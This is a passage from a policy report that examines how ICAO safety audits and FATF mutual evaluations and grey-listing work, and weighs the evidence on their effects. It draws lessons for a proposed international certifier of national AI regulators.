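This division of labour lets ICAO publish an embarrassing finding without having to enforce it against a member, and it lets a government consider its own passengers' safety before it acts. However, it also makes the consequences of a finding unpredictable. The IAIO proposal is meant to remove that uncertainty by requiring members to write the trade penalty into law beforehand.

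### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand's Department of Civil Aviation in January 2015. The auditors found that the department had been licensing airlines without adequate checks and had too few qualified inspectors to carry them out. ICAO raised a significant safety concern.

In March, before ICAO had published the warning, Japan and South Korea refused to let Thai airlines add flights, though existing services continued. This harmed new airlines most, because they had bought or leased aircraft for routes they could no longer open. NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X, two low-cost airlines, had to cancel or rearrange flights to both countries.

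Thailand did not fix the problem in time, and ICAO published the concern on 18 June. On 1 December the FAA downgraded the country to Category 2. The immediate damage was small, since Thai Airways had ended its last US route in October. On 10 December the European Commission reviewed the same regulator and chose not to ban any Thai airline.

The government had meanwhile abolished the department. In October 2015 it created the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand as a separate regulator and left the state's airports to another body. The new authority brought in advisers from the consultancy arm of Britain's aviation regulator and began rechecking every Thai airline that flew abroad. Airlines that had not passed by 1 September 2017 had to stop their international flights. ICAO sent a team that month and lifted the concern on 6 October 2017, two years and nine months after the audit.

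The US market took far longer to reopen. The FAA restored Category 1 only in April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade. ICAO audited Thailand again that August and September, and the country's aerodrome score is now 84.62%.

The pressure on Thailand came from governments whose markets its airlines needed, above all Japan and South Korea. If Thai airlines had flown only to countries that ignored the finding, the audit would have done them little harm. The regulator's failings hurt the airlines whether or not their own aircraft were safe, so they had a strong reason to press for reform. Foreign airlines could take the traffic that Thai airlines lost, and visitor numbers to Thailand kept rising.

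### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The latest edition of the questions applies to audits starting after 1 July 2025, but ICAO delayed the questions on safety management until August 2026. These include the 16 on state safety programmes, which produce a separate score, and others on how regulators oversee airlines' and airports' own safety systems.

Processes are harder to audit than a rule or a staff list. An airline can have a well-written procedure for reporting hazards that no pilot uses. ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish processes that people apply from those that exist only on paper, according to the programme's newsletter, *Insight* (2026). ICAO kept the two possible marks, satisfactory and not satisfactory, so auditors still have to reduce a judgement about quality to one or the other.

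Some countries with experienced regulators criticise the audits. In New Zealand's *A Greater Performance- and Risk-Based Approach to ICAO Audit Programmes*, a 2025 paper co-sponsored by Australia and Canada, the three governments object that the programme is too prescriptive and that ICAO marks states against non-binding guidance in the same way as against formal standards. The second objection is strong, since governments negotiate standards knowing that they will have to follow them. The three governments accept that some states prefer detailed instructions and that the audits still need a common baseline.

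South Africa objects to ICAO's use of outside data. ICAO draws on data from bodies such as the FAA, the EU's aviation agency and the airlines' trade association when it decides which states to audit, and includes some of it in its safety briefings on each country. In *Safety Data and Information from External Stakeholders in Support of USOAP CMA* (2025), South Africa points out that these bodies don't inspect every country and asks ICAO to judge states on its own audits alone. ICAO's draft procedures already keep such data out of the score. But if ICAO ignored a foreign inspector's report of a worn-out aircraft when choosing which states to audit, it would be slower to notice danger.

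In 2026, ICAO set up a study group to consider audit reforms. The group includes experts from three regional bodies and 13 states, including New Zealand and South Africa, and meets from September 2026 to May 2027. It will consider whether audits can focus more on results, how to make them more useful to small states, and whether to change the deadlines for repair plans. ICAO's new head of monitoring, Serkan Simitcioglu, also wants to explore a time limit on old audit results, but ICAO has made no decision.

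The backlog gives the group another reason to look at repairs. In 2025 ICAO's teams recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985.

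## How does the FATF evaluate and grey-list countries?

In an ICAO score, good laws can make up for weak enforcement. The FATF avoids this by keeping its ratings of a country's laws separate from its ratings of the country's results.

Under the FATF's standards, the 40 Recommendations, countries should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, and require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. Casinos, estate agents, lawyers and crypto-asset firms have similar duties. Other Recommendations cover finding a company's real owners, freezing the assets of terrorists and of people who finance weapons of mass destruction, and helping foreign investigators.

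The FATF's 40 members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to most other countries, so the system reaches more than 200 jurisdictions.

### Good laws and poor results

To assess technical compliance, evaluators check whether a country has the required laws and institutions. They rate it on each Recommendation as compliant (no shortcomings), largely compliant (minor shortcomings), partially compliant (moderate shortcomings) or non-compliant (major shortcomings), according to the Institute for Financial Integrity.

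Earlier evaluations concentrated on this part, so a country could copy a model statute, get a good rating and rarely prosecute anyone. In 2013 the FATF therefore added a separate assessment of effectiveness, which covers 11 "immediate outcomes" that a working system should produce. The table lists the outcomes used in the current round, with ratings for an invented country. Its laws are good, and evaluators have rated it compliant or largely compliant on 34 of the 40 Recommendations.

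| Immediate outcome | What the country should achieve | Invented country |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk and coordination | Authorities understand the country's risks and act on them together | Moderate |
| 2. International cooperation | They exchange information and evidence with other countries | Substantial |
| 3. Financial sector | Supervisors oversee banks and crypto-asset firms, which follow the rules | Moderate |
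| 4. Other businesses | The same for casinos, estate agents, lawyers and similar trades | Low |
| 5. Companies and trusts | Criminals can't hide behind them, and authorities can find the real owners | Moderate |
| 6. Financial intelligence | Investigators use reports of suspicious payments | Moderate |
| 7. Money laundering cases | Authorities investigate, prosecute and punish launderers | Low |
| 8. Asset recovery | They confiscate criminals' money and property | Moderate |
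| 9. Terrorist financing cases | They investigate, prosecute and punish those who fund terrorism | Moderate |
| 10. Terrorist funds | They freeze terrorists' assets and protect charities from abuse | Substantial |
| 11. Weapons proliferation | They freeze assets linked to weapons of mass destruction, as the UN requires | Moderate |

The FATF rates effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low. A moderate rating means that the country needs major improvements, and a low rating means that it needs fundamental ones.

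As in an ICAO audit, the government has to supply the proof. Suppose the invented country convicted 900 people of drug trafficking and tax fraud over five years, but only two of money laundering. The evaluators would ask why, and the country would get a low rating on outcome 7 even if its money laundering law were well drafted.

In June 2024, for example, the FATF was worried about Kuwait's ability to produce results (Financial Institutions News, 2024). Kuwait then adopted a new national strategy, improved its legal framework for financial sanctions and made significant progress on the vast majority of the evaluators' recommendations, but the FATF still put it on the grey list in February 2026. Its three remaining tasks, none of which required a new law, were to get more reports of suspicious transactions from estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones, make sure that its register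 of company owners was accurate, and bring more cases over cash carried across its borders.

Poor results are common. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, reports that 43% of FATF countries reached a high or substantial level of effectiveness in the fourth round of evaluations, but only 14% of the regional bodies' members did. *FATF February 2026 Plenary* (Ibekaku-Nwagwu, 2026) reports that 22 of Africa's 54 states went on the grey list under that round, and that modern laws did not keep them off it. Ibekaku-Nwagwu, who chairs the Commonwealth Lawyers Association's anti-corruption committee, attributes many of the failures to a lack of money and trained staff rather than to unwillingness.

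Assessing technical compliance separately from effectiveness would be useful for AI. A regulator with strong legal powers that licensed models before getting its own test results would do well on technical compliance but badly on effectiveness.

Effectiveness is harder to measure than the ratings suggest. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder in a country, so evaluators rely heavily on what the authorities do about it. In the June edition of its *grey list* (2026), the FATF told 11 of the 18 countries still listed to increase their investigations and prosecutions of money laundering. More prosecutions may mean less laundering, or it may only be that prosecutors have learned what the FATF counts. The FATF tries to limit the second possibility by asking for cases that match the country's main risks. An AI certifier that counted refused licences would have the same problem, since a regulator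 could raise its count by refusing harmless models.

### The stages of a mutual evaluation

An evaluation usually takes well over a year:

1. The FATF or a regional body assembles a team of experts from other governments, including lawyers, financial supervisors and investigators. Another organisation sometimes leads the work, as the International Monetary Fund did for Austria.
2. The country sends in its laws and answers a questionnaire about what has changed since the last evaluation. The team studies these from its desks and drafts the technical ratings. It also decides which risks to concentrate on.
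3. The team visits the country, usually for about two weeks. It interviews ministries, supervisors, police and prosecutors, as well as banks and other businesses. Most of the evidence on effectiveness comes from these meetings and from the statistics and case files that the authorities produce.
4. The evaluators write a draft with ratings and recommended actions. The government comments on it, and outside reviewers check that the ratings are consistent with those of other countries.
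5. The plenary, the meeting of all the members, debates the ratings in dispute and adopts the report. It meets three times a year.
6. Reviewers from across the FATF and the regional bodies make a last check of quality and consistency before publication. The FATF (2026) adopted its reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February and planned to publish them in April and May.

The evaluators know from their own jobs how a supervisor or prosecutor can make a weak system look busy. But their own governments will be evaluated too, possibly by officials of the country they are judging, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The voting rule offers some protection because, according to Ibekaku-Nwagwu, the plenary can overrule the evaluators only by consensus, so a country that wants a better rating has to persuade every member.

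### The fifth round

The FATF began its fifth round of evaluations in 2024 and intends to complete it in six years, whereas earlier rounds lasted ten on average. Under the procedures for this round (FATF 2022, last amended June 2026), the order in which it evaluates countries depends on the time since a country's last assessment, its level of risk, and the size of its economy and financial sector.

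Belgium and Malaysia were the first two members evaluated, and the FATF (2025) adopted their reports in October 2025. Austria, Italy and Singapore followed, and then Canada and Türkiye in June 2026. Evaluators visited the United States in March 2026.

The main change is that, after the report, a country receives a "roadmap" of key recommended actions, the most important improvements its evaluators want, and has three years to carry them out. If it fails, it automatically faces measures that can include a public statement of concern from the FATF.

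In October 2026 the FATF also decided on a faster, narrower kind of review. It will choose countries with significant activity in virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, and examine how well they apply the standards for that sector. It plans to publish results in June and October 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). The FATF has not named the countries or explained exactly how it will select them. AI changes at least as fast as cryptocurrency, so a certifier of AI regulators would probably need similar reviews between its full audits.

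### Which ratings lead to a review

A group within the FATF, the International Co-operation Review Group, examines countries that might belong on the grey list. Poor results send a country to the group in either of two ways:

- it has a low rating on at least six of the 11 outcomes; or
- it has a low or moderate rating on at least nine of them, including at least two low ones.

A country can also qualify for review because of its laws. In the fourth round, a country qualified if it was rated partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 20 Recommendations, or on at least three of six basic ones, which include those on making money laundering a crime and on identifying customers. The FATF can also review a country that stays out of the regional bodies or blocks publication of its evaluation. A member government or a regional body can nominate a country that it considers a serious threat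 to the financial system.

The invented country in the table has two low ratings and seven moderate ones, just enough to meet the second test. If the plenary raised either low rating to moderate, the country would have only one low rating and would avoid the review. Raising any moderate rating to substantial would also avoid it, by leaving eight low or moderate ratings instead of nine. The country's good laws do not affect this test. Because a single rating can decide whether a country is reviewed, its government has good reason to contest that rating at the plenary.

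Ratings are only half of the decision. In October 2024 the FATF (2024) changed its economic criteria for the fifth round, to concentrate on countries that pose greater risks to the international financial system. A country that meets the ratings test has priority for active review if any of these is true:

- it is an FATF member;
- the World Bank classes it as a high-income country, and it has more than two banks;
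- its financial sector has assets of more than $10 billion. The FATF measures this by broad money, which is roughly the cash and bank deposits in the economy.

If the invented country is neither an FATF member nor rich but has $14 billion in broad money, it goes to active review. With $8 billion and the same ratings, it would not have priority and would probably continue to report to its regional body.

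The FATF does not prioritize the United Nations' least developed countries for review unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk. A country under review normally has a year after its report is published to make progress before the FATF decides whether to list it, but a least developed country can get two. The FATF thinks the changes could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

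Broad money is a crude but sensible guide to how much damage one country's weak controls can do to others. It is harder to think of an equivalent for AI, because a country with a small economy might host a very large foreign-owned data centre, or a company that releases a powerful model for anyone to download.

The FATF has not yet listed a country under the new criteria. The four countries it listed in 2026 all had evaluations from 2024, under the fourth round's rules. It listed each one 17 to 20 months after the adoption of its report.

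### The action plan and removal

When the FATF lists a country, its government makes a public political commitment to an action plan with deadlines. Kuwait has three items to complete, while Lebanon and Vietnam have ten each. The FATF can review progress at each plenary, but a country with no immediate deadline may postpone its report, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did in June 2026.

Once the FATF decides that a country has substantially completed its plan, it sends a team to the country to check that the authorities have started to apply the reforms and are keeping them up, and that the government is still committed to them. If the team is satisfied, the FATF can remove the country from the list at its next plenary.

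Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco reached this stage in June 2026 and came off the list on 30 October. Côte d'Ivoire had been on it for two years and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four. The Congolese government's reforms included appointing supervisors for every non-financial sector that the standards cover and giving its financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports of suspicious payments, enough resources to do its work.

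The need for a visit can also keep a country on the list. Syria and Yemen have been under monitoring since 2010. By June 2014 both had passed the laws and set up the procedures in their plans, but the FATF has never considered it safe enough to send a team. It can't confirm that the reforms are being applied, so both countries are still on the list 12 years later. An AI certifier that insisted on seeing a regulator at work would sometimes have to leave a country uncertified for reasons unrelated to its regulator.

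Missing a deadline has no automatic consequence. All of Vietnam's deadlines expired in May 2025, and the country is still on the grey list. In October 2026 the FATF expressed significant concern and gave Vietnam until the next plenary, in February 2027, to make tangible improvements before it considers further steps. Cameroon, Haiti and South Sudan had also missed all their deadlines by June, but the FATF only encouraged them to continue. One possible further step is to move a country from the grey list to the black list, as the FATF did with Myanmar in 2022.

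### What the lists ask of other countries

The FATF encourages governments and firms to consider its findings on grey-listed countries when they assess risk. It does not order sanctions against these countries or ask for enhanced due diligence, meaning extra checks on customers and payments. It also opposes "derisking", in which banks drop whole classes of customers to avoid risk. Banks, investors and other governments decide for themselves how to react, and a bank may turn away a customer whose checks would cost more than the account earns.

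Regulators often relay the FATF's grey-listing decisions to the firms they oversee. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages the firms it licenses to consider the risks of grey-listed countries, while acknowledging that the FATF has not called for extra checks. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American institutions in October to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

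Some governments have gone further and written the lists into their own laws, which they can change. British law used to require extra checks on customers from "high-risk third countries", which included those on the grey list. Since 30 June 2026 the automatic requirement has covered only the black list, as HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains. A British bank must still run extra checks on any customer it considers high-risk, but no longer has to do so just because the customer lives in Kenya, which remained on the grey list when the rule changed. The automatic trade bans in the IAIO proposal are meant to prevent governments from weakening the consequences of a listing in this way.

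The black list, officially the list of high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action, is closer to a sanction. The FATF calls on all countries to apply enhanced due diligence to the countries on it and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. For North Korea, these include closing its banks' branches abroad and ending correspondent relationships, the arrangements through which banks make payments for each other across borders. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, also describes countermeasures against Iran, such as restrictions on opening branches of its banks. For Myanmar, the FATF asks only for enhanced due diligence, but it will consider countermeasures if the country makes no progress by February 2027. The FATF relies on national governments to carry out even these measures.

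### The lists after the October 2026 plenary

The black list did not change in 2026 and consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The grey list grew in February and shrank in October:

| Plenary | Added | Removed | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None | 22 |
| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia | 22 |
| October 2026 | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco | 18 |

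The 18 jurisdictions still on the grey list are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen.

None of the 18 is a member of the FATF. Members can be grey-listed too, as Türkiye was until June 2024 and South Africa until October 2025. Russia, whose membership the FATF suspended in 2023, is on neither list.

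## Do audits and listings change what states do?

An international finding can change a country's laws, how its authorities enforce them, and the amount of harm the laws are meant to prevent. Each of these changes needs its own evidence, as in the case of Kuwait. The FATF removed Kuwait from its list in 2015, after Kuwait had changed its laws, and relisted it in 2026 because the laws were not producing enough results. Neither decision is evidence of how much criminal money passed through Kuwait in between.

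### New laws

The best evidence that listing changes laws is *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019), which compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries made it a crime to finance terrorism. The samples in its appendix range from 87 to 137 countries, of which between 39 and 74 passed such a law. Among countries without the law, a listed country was about six to ten times as likely as an unlisted one to pass it at any given time, depending on the model.

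For example, if an unlisted country had a 1% chance of passing the law in any month, a ratio of nine would give a listed country a 9% chance. Over a year, the chance of passing it would be about 11% for the unlisted country and 68% for the listed one.

Morse argues that banks and investors enforce the listings by lending less to listed countries and making business with them more expensive. Banks in the listed country then press their government for new laws, according to UCLA's summary of Morse's book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

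Listing had a larger effect on countries with closer ties to world markets, which fits this explanation because those countries have more to lose. However, few listed countries had very close ties, so the estimate for them is imprecise.

Listing also brings an action plan and often technical help. Morse's ratio combines their effects with the effect of the threat, so it doesn't show what a trade penalty would achieve alone.

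### Does money leave listed countries?

If Morse is right about the banks, listed countries should lose foreign money. Morse estimated that their cross-border bank liabilities, mainly deposits and debt, fell by about 15%, or by about a quarter in another version of the model with a larger sample. As a check, Morse treated countries listed in 2010–2012 as if they had been listed in 2006–2008, and found no fall. This suggests that they were not already losing money before the FATF acted.

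Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, found a serious weakness in the banking result. Morse had data on 47 listed countries, but the model dropped every observation that lacked a figure for inflation, debt or another control variable, which left only ten. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the controls, they still found the fall in the same sample, but not when they used all 47 listed countries. They also found no effect on foreign portfolio investment.

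Their test has a weakness too. To include the missing countries, they had to drop the controls, so other economic changes could have hidden a real effect. But they give good reason to doubt that the ten countries were typical.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP, a very large effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. The main sample covers 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, from 2000 to 2017, and the FATF had grey-listed 28 of them. Lasso, a machine-learning method, selected the controls from 2,842 candidates, which left the researchers less room to choose controls that gave a striking result.

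GDP here means one quarter's output. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in an average quarter around the listing.

The result depends on the number of quarters included. The main estimate covers the period from three quarters before the FATF's announcement to three quarters after it. With only one quarter on each side, the fall in inflows was 4.8% of GDP. Inflows also tended to recover after the initial drop. Only about 0.7% of the observations came from periods of grey-listing, so a few unusual countries could have had a large influence on the result.

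*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, tries to separate the effect of the listing itself from the effect of what banks had already learned during the evaluation. It finds that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the example above. A second method, which looked for a sudden change when the FATF published its decision, gave a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

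Several older studies found smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold cite Robert Kudrle's 2009 study of 38 tax havens, which found little systematic effect on bank flows. They also cite a study of 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, seven of them listed, in which foreign direct investment fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramaki used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages. They found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but found no consistent change in the number they sent.

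The direction of the effect may even have changed over time. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports mostly negative correlations between listing and economic indicators in 2008–2015, but some positive ones later, including with stock market value. It warns against treating any of these correlations as proof of an effect.

A modest and partly temporary loss of inflows seems more likely than a collapse or no effect. The threat of listing may still lead governments that overestimate the harm to pass laws. Case-Ruchala and Nance report that most FATF insiders consider the lists necessary, and suggest that people may not have updated their beliefs about how the lists affect markets. An AI certifier might benefit from the same fear at first, but probably not after several countries had lost their certificates without much harm.

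### Why listed countries are hard to compare with others

The FATF lists countries because of weaknesses that can also put off investors. In Morse's data for early 2010, listed countries were on average less democratic than unlisted ones, with less capable governments and less credit for private borrowers. For a fairer comparison, Morse matched 12 listed countries with 12 unlisted ones that had a similar estimated chance of being listed. The match was still poor on government capability and private credit, which were both lower in the unlisted group.

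The timing of listings can also make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Of the 57 countries in Morse's table of listings up to mid-2016, 33 were listed in 2010, shortly after the global financial crisis. One was Greece, which had to ask for an international bailout that year. Money that left because of the debt crisis would look like an effect of the FATF listing.

Banks and investors may also react before the FATF lists a country. The evaluation report usually appears long before a listing, and Kida and Paetzold found that money began leaving a few quarters ahead of the announcement. Studies that include those quarters may count losses that the listing did not cause, but leaving them out misses part of the damage. This is probably one reason Kida and Paetzold's estimate is three to six times as large as Lagarda and Verastegui's.

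### Laws that exist mainly on paper

*Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that almost every country has now adopted the FATF's standards. The FATF's low ratings of countries' effectiveness suggest that enforcement is well behind adoption.

According to Morse's table, eight of the 18 jurisdictions now on the grey list had already left it once by June 2016: Angola, Bolivia, Kenya, Kuwait, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Venezuela and Vietnam. Some may have let their systems decay, but the FATF also made its test harder in 2013 by adding a separate assessment of effectiveness. Either way, getting off the list the first time did not leave them with systems that could meet the later test.

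Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to hide their identity and wrote to private firms that set up companies. Some of the messages mentioned the FATF and its rules. Mentioning them made no significant difference to whether the firms complied, so a law requiring firms to identify their customers did not guarantee that they would.

Governments that fear a listing may focus on what assessors can see. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can harm developing countries economically and trap them in cycles of superficial compliance.

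The FATF's effectiveness ratings are supposed to expose this problem. Ronald Pol, a critic of the system, doubts that they do. His *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018) argues that the FATF describes activities and outputs as outcomes. For example, a country can show that its banks filed 50,000 reports of suspicious payments without showing that criminals found it any harder to use their money.

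In aviation, many scores fell between one ICAO audit and the next, which shows that a good result doesn't last by itself. Even more might have fallen without the audits, so the declines can't show that auditing failed. But states' slow progress in fixing known safety problems suggests that audits change enforcement less than rules.

### Criminal money and terrorism

Pol goes further and argues that anti-money-laundering rules have almost no effect on criminal money. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's estimate that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion criminals make each year, or 0.1%. The rules cost banks and other businesses more than $300 billion a year, about $100 for every dollar authorities intercept.

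These figures are rough, and Pol acknowledges in the abstract, which appears in Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021), that the data are poorly validated. But authorities would be seizing a tiny share even if the figures were badly wrong. If criminals made only $1 trillion a year, the $3 billion seized would be 0.3% of it.

It's less clear that a low seizure rate means the rules have failed. They might deter some crimes, or help police find a kidnapper through a bank account with little money in it. If the rules drove launderers out of a country, its authorities might seize less, and Pol's measure would fall. In *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018), Pol uses the seizure rate only as an interim stand-in for effectiveness.

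Officials do not agree on a better measure, partly because they disagree about the aim. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda 2018) reports that officials and prosecutors around the European Union named a range of goals besides reducing money laundering.

Terrorism offers another test because attacks are easier to count than criminal money. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) reports doctoral research on terrorist attacks and casualties, using listing data up to 2018. Terrorism was still rising in countries three years after the FATF listed them, and the relationship was statistically significant in seven of eight models. The researcher calls the findings preliminary, and the violence may have helped cause the listings, since the FATF may list a country partly because terrorists raise money there.

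The FATF's rules may also have little effect on terrorism. Al Jarani argues on the *Yale Law & Policy Review*'s website that they work poorly against terrorists who finance themselves or use hawala, an informal system for transferring money. Al Jarani says developing countries adopt the rules anyway because they can't risk being listed.

Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results concern money in formal financial channels and do not show whether listing reduces crime. Studies of capital flows measure the penalty for being listed, so even a perfect one could not settle Pol's argument. An AI certifier would have the same difficulty showing whether its listings reduced AI incidents, unless governments began recording incidents consistently before the first audits.

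### Audit scores and plane crashes

Aviation regulators have a much clearer measure of harm, because airliner crashes are hard to conceal. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes an ICAO report's statement that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates". By the end of 2010, ICAO had audited 93% of its member states, and operators from those states accounted for 99% of air traffic, so it could compare almost the whole industry.

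Such a correlation makes the score useful as a warning about where accidents are more likely, but it doesn't show that raising a country's score would prevent any. Rich countries can afford better regulators as well as newer aircraft, better airports and more pilot training. They would probably have fewer accidents than poor countries even if ICAO had never audited them.

Following one country before and after an audit would remove some of these differences, but accidents are too rare for this to work well. A country with 100,000 flights a year and two accidents per million flights can expect two accidents a decade. If better oversight halved the rate, it could expect one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Researchers can count less serious incidents instead, but a better regulator may record more of them. Many states also investigate poorly, and accident investigation was among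 the lowest-scoring audit areas in ICAO's latest report, at 56.05%.

US downgrades have definite dates, which makes their effects on traffic easier to trace. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add US routes until the agency restored the country's top rating in September 2023. US airlines could still expand in the same market, so a fall in Mexican airlines' share of passengers would not mean that fewer people were flying. Mexico amended its aviation laws in 2023 to help regain the rating. The FAA had already downgraded Mexico for about four months in 2010, so the improvements that ended the first downgrade had not lasted.

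A downgrade is weaker evidence about safety, because closer inspections, limits on growth and reform of the regulator all come at about the same time. If accidents then become less common, it is hard to tell which change caused the drop.

### Which treaties achieve their aims?

Trager and colleagues rest part of their case for trade penalties on the review of treaties by Steven Hoffman's team. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. It then combined their estimates, using the 82 higher-quality studies for its main analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims.

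That result does not show what a trade penalty would add to a treaty on safety. A trade agreement may succeed partly because its aim is easy to reach and measure. If two countries cut their tariffs, importers have an immediate reason to buy more, and customs records show whether they do. A health treaty might have to change the habits of millions of people who gain nothing from it in the short term.

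The studies also measured success in different ways. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists trade flows, economic growth and health among the possible outcomes. A rise in trade after a trade agreement and a fall in deaths after a health agreement both count as successes, but governments control trade much more directly than deaths.

The review's findings on enforcement are more relevant to the IAIO. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) concludes that enforcement mechanisms could make environmental and other treaties more effective, which supports the general idea of a penalty. However, governments may accept strict enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. The leading AI powers have not agreed to any such mechanism, so results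 from treaties whose members did agree may not apply to them.

### When banks leave and charities suffer

When banks respond to a listing by closing accounts, honest importers and families who depend on money from relatives abroad lose a service because of their government's failings.

Correspondent banking has been shrinking for many reasons besides the FATF's lists. Lagarda and Verastegui cite reports by the Financial Stability Board and a committee of central banks that document a persistent decline in correspondent relationships since 2015 and growing concentration in fewer banks. Their own estimates suggest that listing does lasting damage. Countries that came off the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the lost flows, probably because new banking relationships are expensive to build. They also cite evidence that listed countries receive less development aid and less multilateral lending,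 which might otherwise have helped pay for better regulators.

The FATF, which opposes derisking, began a project in 2021 on the unintended consequences of its standards. In 2025 it revised the standards to put more emphasis on proportionate checks and on simpler checks for low-risk customers. The revisions make it easier for a bank to justify keeping a customer, but the bank still pays for the checks and risks a fine.

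Charities have suffered for a different reason. After the September 2001 attacks, the FATF asked countries to prevent terrorists from using non-profit organisations to raise or move money. Until 2016 its standard described such organisations as "particularly vulnerable". Governments hostile to their critics could present tighter control of charities as compliance with an international duty.

In 2020, Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the records of dozens of journalists, campaigners and civil society groups. In December that year, Türkiye passed a law against financing weapons of mass destruction that also let the interior ministry suspend association officers charged with terrorism. The government cited the FATF's evaluation as a reason for the law. The FATF still grey-listed Türkiye in October 2021 and urged it to supervise non-profits according to the risk they posed.

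An AI certifier could create the same opening if its standards required regulators to control access to powerful models. A government might cite those standards to justify refusing a licence to a newspaper or an opposition party, and an auditor who checked only for lax regulation could count the refusal as good enforcement.

In 2023 the FATF amended its standard on charities to require focused and proportionate measures that do not unduly disrupt legitimate work. In the current round, evaluators now have to consider whether a country's controls on charities are too harsh as well as whether they are too weak.

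## Should the review be voluntary or mandatory?

The terms "voluntary" and "mandatory" describe only whether a state may refuse a review. The designers of an AI certifier would also have to decide who conducts the review, who can read the result, and what consequences follow a bad one. The table shows how differently existing systems combine these choices.

| System | May a state refuse? | Who assesses? | Who sees the result? | What can follow a bad result? |
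|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO assessments, 1995–1998 | Yes | ICAO teams | The assessed state | Advice and a repair plan |
| ICAO audits today | No, but it can postpone | ICAO auditors, many on loan from governments | Governments see the report, the public sees scores | Other countries may restrict its airlines |
| FATF evaluations | In practice, no | Officials from other governments | Everyone | Grey or black listing |
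| Nuclear regulatory reviews | Yes | Regulators from other countries and UN staff | The government decides | A follow-up visit |
| Medicines benchmarking | Yes | Teams led by the World Health Organization | Everyone sees which regulators reached the upper levels | Vaccine makers can lose access to UN buyers |

A country can lose foreign capital over the findings of an FATF peer review, even though "peer review" sounds milder than "audit". Peers also review nuclear regulators, but a poor report carries no penalty.

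A review is mandatory if a state has promised in advance to accept it. Even then, the review needs the government's cooperation, since no international body can force its way into a ministry. Joining the IAIO would technically be voluntary, but a country that stayed out would lose trade with every certified country.

### How ICAO's reviews became compulsory

The pressure for aviation audits began with US assessments of foreign regulators, which the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program* dates to August 1992. Three years later, some governments complained that ICAO had no way to check whether its members were supervising their airlines. According to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, ICAO then offered to assess any state that asked. Donations from members funded the assessments, and only the assessed state saw the results. The assessments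 covered pilots' licences, aircraft operations and airworthiness, which ICAO considered the "exportable" activities because other countries receive the pilots and the aircraft.

ICAO carried out 67 assessments in two years and found weak oversight around the world. By October 1998, only 85 of its 185 members had asked for one, as ICAO's Council president, Assad Kotaite, told Warwick in an interview for *Flight International*.

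Aviation officials from 145 states had already backed compulsory audits at a conference in Montreal in November 1997. ICAO's explanation is that auditing every state, with the regular budget paying, would hold them all to the same criteria. FlightGlobal reported another motive. Many countries resented being policed by American and European officials, and the officials were tired of the role. A European Commission regulator said, "Instead of us being the bad guys, Icao will take that role".

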